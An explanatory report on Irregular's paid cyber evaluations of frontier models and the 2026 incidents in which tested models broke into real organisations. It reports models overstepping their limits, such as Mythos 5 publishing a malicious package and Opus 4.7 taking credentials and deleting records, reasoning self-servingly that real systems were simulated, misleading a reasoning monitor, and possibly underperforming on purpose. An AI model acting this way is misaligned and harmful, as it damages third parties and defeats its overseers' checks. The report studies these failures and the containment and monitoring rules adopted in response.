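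During the test Astra found several zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had turned off a protective layer, and a real attack would need a second flaw to get past it. A third let a phone app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular withheld the details while it reported the flaws to those responsible for the software.

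These discoveries are stronger evidence than the scores, since a software maker can confirm a flaw without trusting Irregular. In an earlier example, the company reported in December 2025 that its evaluation system had found three zero-days in two open-source programs, Soft Serve and QuickJS, while staff were making the tests more realistic. The developers have since fixed the flaws.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the level above GPT-5.5's High rating. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had linked the Critical rating to novel attacks on hardened targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI presumably relied on other tests or on another part of its definition.

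### What the scores say about real attacks

A model may be less dangerous than its success in a simulation suggests. Testers plant a flaw in the simulation, so a solution always exists, but a real target may have no usable flaw. A simulated company also has no staff who might notice something odd and disconnect a server. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.5 separately, gave a similar caveat about its own exercises. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defences.

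The scores can also understate what a model could do, because a determined attacker may give it more time or better tools. The institute found that performance was still improving when attempts reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes). XBOW (2025), which sells automated security testing, reported that GPT-5's performance more than doubled when it ran in XBOW's agent system. XBOW has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible that better tools have a large effect. OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower limit on what its models can do.

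The small number of challenges adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI and Irregular both gave weight to GPT-5's failure on all four hard challenges, but a model able to solve 30% of challenges at that level would fail all four about a quarter of the time. The published averages for Irregular's tests also lack margins of error, which outsiders cannot calculate without access to the challenges.

A model might also do badly on purpose. METR, a research non-profit that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, saw it reason about being tested and sometimes change its approach. METR thought GPT-5 probably couldn't fake the results convincingly, but that a more capable model might. A model's failure to capture one of Irregular's flags is much weaker evidence about its ability than a success, which proves it can do the task.

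### Whether a paid evaluator can be independent

Outsiders who rely on Irregular's results have to trust a company that the developers pay. Irregular is also close to the developers in other ways. Sequoia Capital praises it for "embedding directly" with the labs, and Irregular, in its post on Astra, thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. In its account of the 2026 break-ins, Irregular acknowledged delaying publication until the affected customers had commented, which was considerate to them but made the public wait.

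Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra omitted unfavourable results from outside testers. But OpenAI included them in the much longer system card.

There is still a good case for paid testing. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and somebody has to pay for thousands of runs. Developers can give a contractor early access and a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which they would not offer to everyone. Outside testers may also notice what the developer misses. For example, GPT-5 did no better than earlier models on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag exercises, but Pattern Labs found that it solved several challenges that o3 had failed to solve.

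That result and Irregular's conclusion that Astra could threaten real systems are some evidence against the suspicion that the company plays down danger to please its customers. But a developer may want a high score so it can advertise its model as good at finding flaws for defenders. A wish to please customers could therefore push the results in either direction.

The best available check on Irregular's results is to compare them with those of government testers. The UK institute also found GPT-5.5 stronger than GPT-5.4, with scores of 90.5% and 71.4% on its expert tasks when each model had five attempts. This supports Irregular's finding that GPT-5.5 is stronger, but doesn't confirm its exact figures. A government tester could check those figures by rerunning a sample of Irregular's private challenges under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep the challenges out of training data.

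Even a fully independent test may come too late for some risks. METR noted that by the time it received GPT-5, the best time to guard against misuse inside OpenAI or theft of the model's weights had already passed.

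## The 2026 tests in which models broke into real organisations

During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during tests in environments that Irregular had built. The earliest known case dates from January, but Irregular and its customers learned of the problem only in late July. The public then heard about it in stages over seven weeks.

### How the break-ins came to light

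On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an unrelated accident in which its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin looking for anything similar in its own tests two days later. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

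Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six ended in break-ins, four at the same company and one each at two other organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July. By the time it published its findings, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Irregular alerted OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) made its case public on 4 August. Meta's case became public two days later, and Calcalist counted it as the third known case of the same error. Irregular published its account on 14 August. Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) that Google's confirmation came last.

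| Made public | Model | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records |
| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems |
| 30 July | An internal Anthropic research model | Broke into a company's web application |
| 4 August | An OpenAI model | Broke into a website and used credentials it found |
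| 6 August | A Meta model | Broke into a company |
| 9 September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini | Broke into three company systems in May |

Anthropic missed the January case in its first search. Its staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

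### Why the models attacked real companies

Irregular had designed one of the scenarios to test whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a medium-sized company's protected database. Its engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether a real business used it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave models the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in four, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. Irregular says models from a few of its customers attacked the same website.

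Anthropic's prompts made the mistake easier to make. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Claude could mistake a real website for part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

It is less clear how the connection came to be open. Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding would mean the two companies had different ideas of the intended setup, while a misconfiguration would mean nobody intended the setup that was used. Lahav supported the second explanation at a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), he said that the isolation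 controls were not configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day. But if the January break-in had the same cause, as Anthropic's account suggests, the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months.

Several things made the break-ins hard to spot. Anthropic's seven runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says that models usually went astray late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring software flags behaviour that the testers want to see. Anthropic had mostly checked samples of transcripts after the tests ended. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

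Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with this. But even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a pre-release test of 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one break-in. The overall rate also does not show how often models left the simulation in the scenarios where incidents occurred, and Irregular gave no separate figure for those.

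### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular wrote that all the disclosures concerned the same issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it describes all three incidents, and only the Opus 4.7 case involved a matching name. The two accounts would agree if Irregular meant that the same open connection caused every case. But the fault would then have been in the environment, and switching off one scenario would not have fixed it.

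Irregular said in its post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until five weeks after the post. Constantin reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. If so, Irregular knew about Google's case when it published, and readers had no way of knowing that another customer was involved.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* had already pointed out that the post gave no total count of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the reporter that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also said that "[n]othing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" and objected that it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no way to check them.

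Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. He argued that only one could be the real cause, but the first two can both be true, since a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure site. The third matters more, because Irregular proposes to keep rechecking names as new websites appear. If the site already existed when Irregular chose the name, as its account implies, Irregular needed a better first check.

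Woodward also objects to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. The statement is probably true, but Irregular's customers were the AI developers, not the organisations the models broke into. A reader could easily take it to mean that nobody lost any data, although Anthropic had already reported that Claude took credentials and reached a company's database.

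Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". Irregular had explained that test logs are difficult to monitor. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the consultancy TrustedSec, said that monitoring them was essentially the company's job and that it should have solved the problem before selling its services.

Irregular wrote that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but did not say how many parties there were or when it happened. The article is therefore unfair to Irregular in claiming that the post did not mention whether affected third parties had been notified.

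Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the post. A week earlier, a spokesperson had told The Record that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". The reporter contrasted this with Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5 had gone to "extensive lengths" to publish its package. Both descriptions may be fair, because Anthropic also says its models used basic techniques, and Mythos 5 was remarkable mainly for its persistence.

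Nevo was more conciliatory in an August interview, Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. In September he told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had strengthened. Part of this claim has independent support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they were still working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). But clients may stay because they have few alternatives. The same article names only METR and Apollo Research as other organisations able to do advanced testing of this kind.

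*A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), from the partisan outlet Effort, is a more political attack. It calls Irregular an "Israeli Effective Altruist firm" and alleges links between its founders and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Even if the links exist, they do not explain why the tests had an open internet connection.

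### Whether the models were also at fault

Irregular argued that the matching-name incident revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. The real website lacked common security measures, so most frontier models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it does not explain why some models carried on after seeing signs that the target was real.

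In July Anthropic largely agreed with Irregular. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks the incidents showed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

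The main evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model partway through its original run, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. The three models from the July disclosure differed in how they responded.

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then argued that the internet must be simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof. When the researchers showed individual results from the run to other copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Something about being in the middle of the task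 therefore seems to have distorted the model's interpretation of the evidence.

Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because it had the right name and was reachable from the test network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the most damaging July incident.

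The internal research model first concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that newer models might behave better. But when the researchers later resampled the run, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. Globes reports that Google's models also stopped once they recognised a real website, but this is also weak evidence of how they would usually behave.

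The fourth case has been studied less. According to Anthropic's summary, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it couldn't abort its task, which suggests that a test should give the model a way to stop.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

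Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments, not models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and says that cybersecurity standards published years ago could have prevented the failures. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation only determines what a model can reach, and the resampling experiments show that the models' own conduct added to the danger. Anthropic was judging its own products, but its September conclusion is easier to believe because it is less flattering to them than the July one.

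### The British incident and the case for internet access

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident that summer and disclosed far more about it. On 25 July it began a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. Some models went beyond the simulated networks. The Record reports that Mythos 5 posed online as fictitious people, inserted malicious code into a real software project and tried to phish real developers. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

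According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A week later, the institute published a technical report in which it named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. A spokesperson told The Record that the investigation had found no harm. Irregular's post contains no comparable count, model names or times.

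The institute was freer to publish because it is a government body and Irregular has commercial customers. A total count might have exposed Google before Google was ready. But Irregular could have said, without identifying anyone, when the connection was first open and when the company closed it.

The British case is also relevant to whether hacking tests should have internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model could do. Yet models in the British case misused outside services even though the institute's prompt identified the networks they could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. The prompt did not explain what the models could and could not do online, which the institute considers a possible cause.

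### New rules and unfinished inquiries

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July disclosure. By 31 August it had resumed them under new conditions, which it asks every organisation to accept before testing these models with reduced cyber safeguards.

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. Exceptions depend on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area.
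- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, so that the evaluator can find weaknesses before the real test.
- Every challenge has a possible solution. Models that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere, as Claude did in at least two of the incidents.
- The prompt lists permitted targets and actions, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
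- A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise watches the model throughout, alerts a human and ends any run that breaks the rules.

Requiring every challenge to be solvable would rule out the deliberately impossible tasks that Irregular has sometimes set. The value of monitoring depends heavily on the kind of monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

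OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves internet access and the use of reduced safeguards in outside tests. It also said it would contribute to Irregular's promised white paper.

The legal consequences were unclear that month. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when The Record asked whether law enforcement had contacted them or whether any victims were considering legal action. In November Thallam suggested that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

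Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Irregular earns most of its revenue from developers, so it would struggle to meet the second requirement. Anthropic also announced in the update that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

METR is investigating the four incidents in a separate project, under an agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. No METR report on the incidents seems to have appeared by early December.

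A different METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some idea of what the public may eventually see. In the report, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal.
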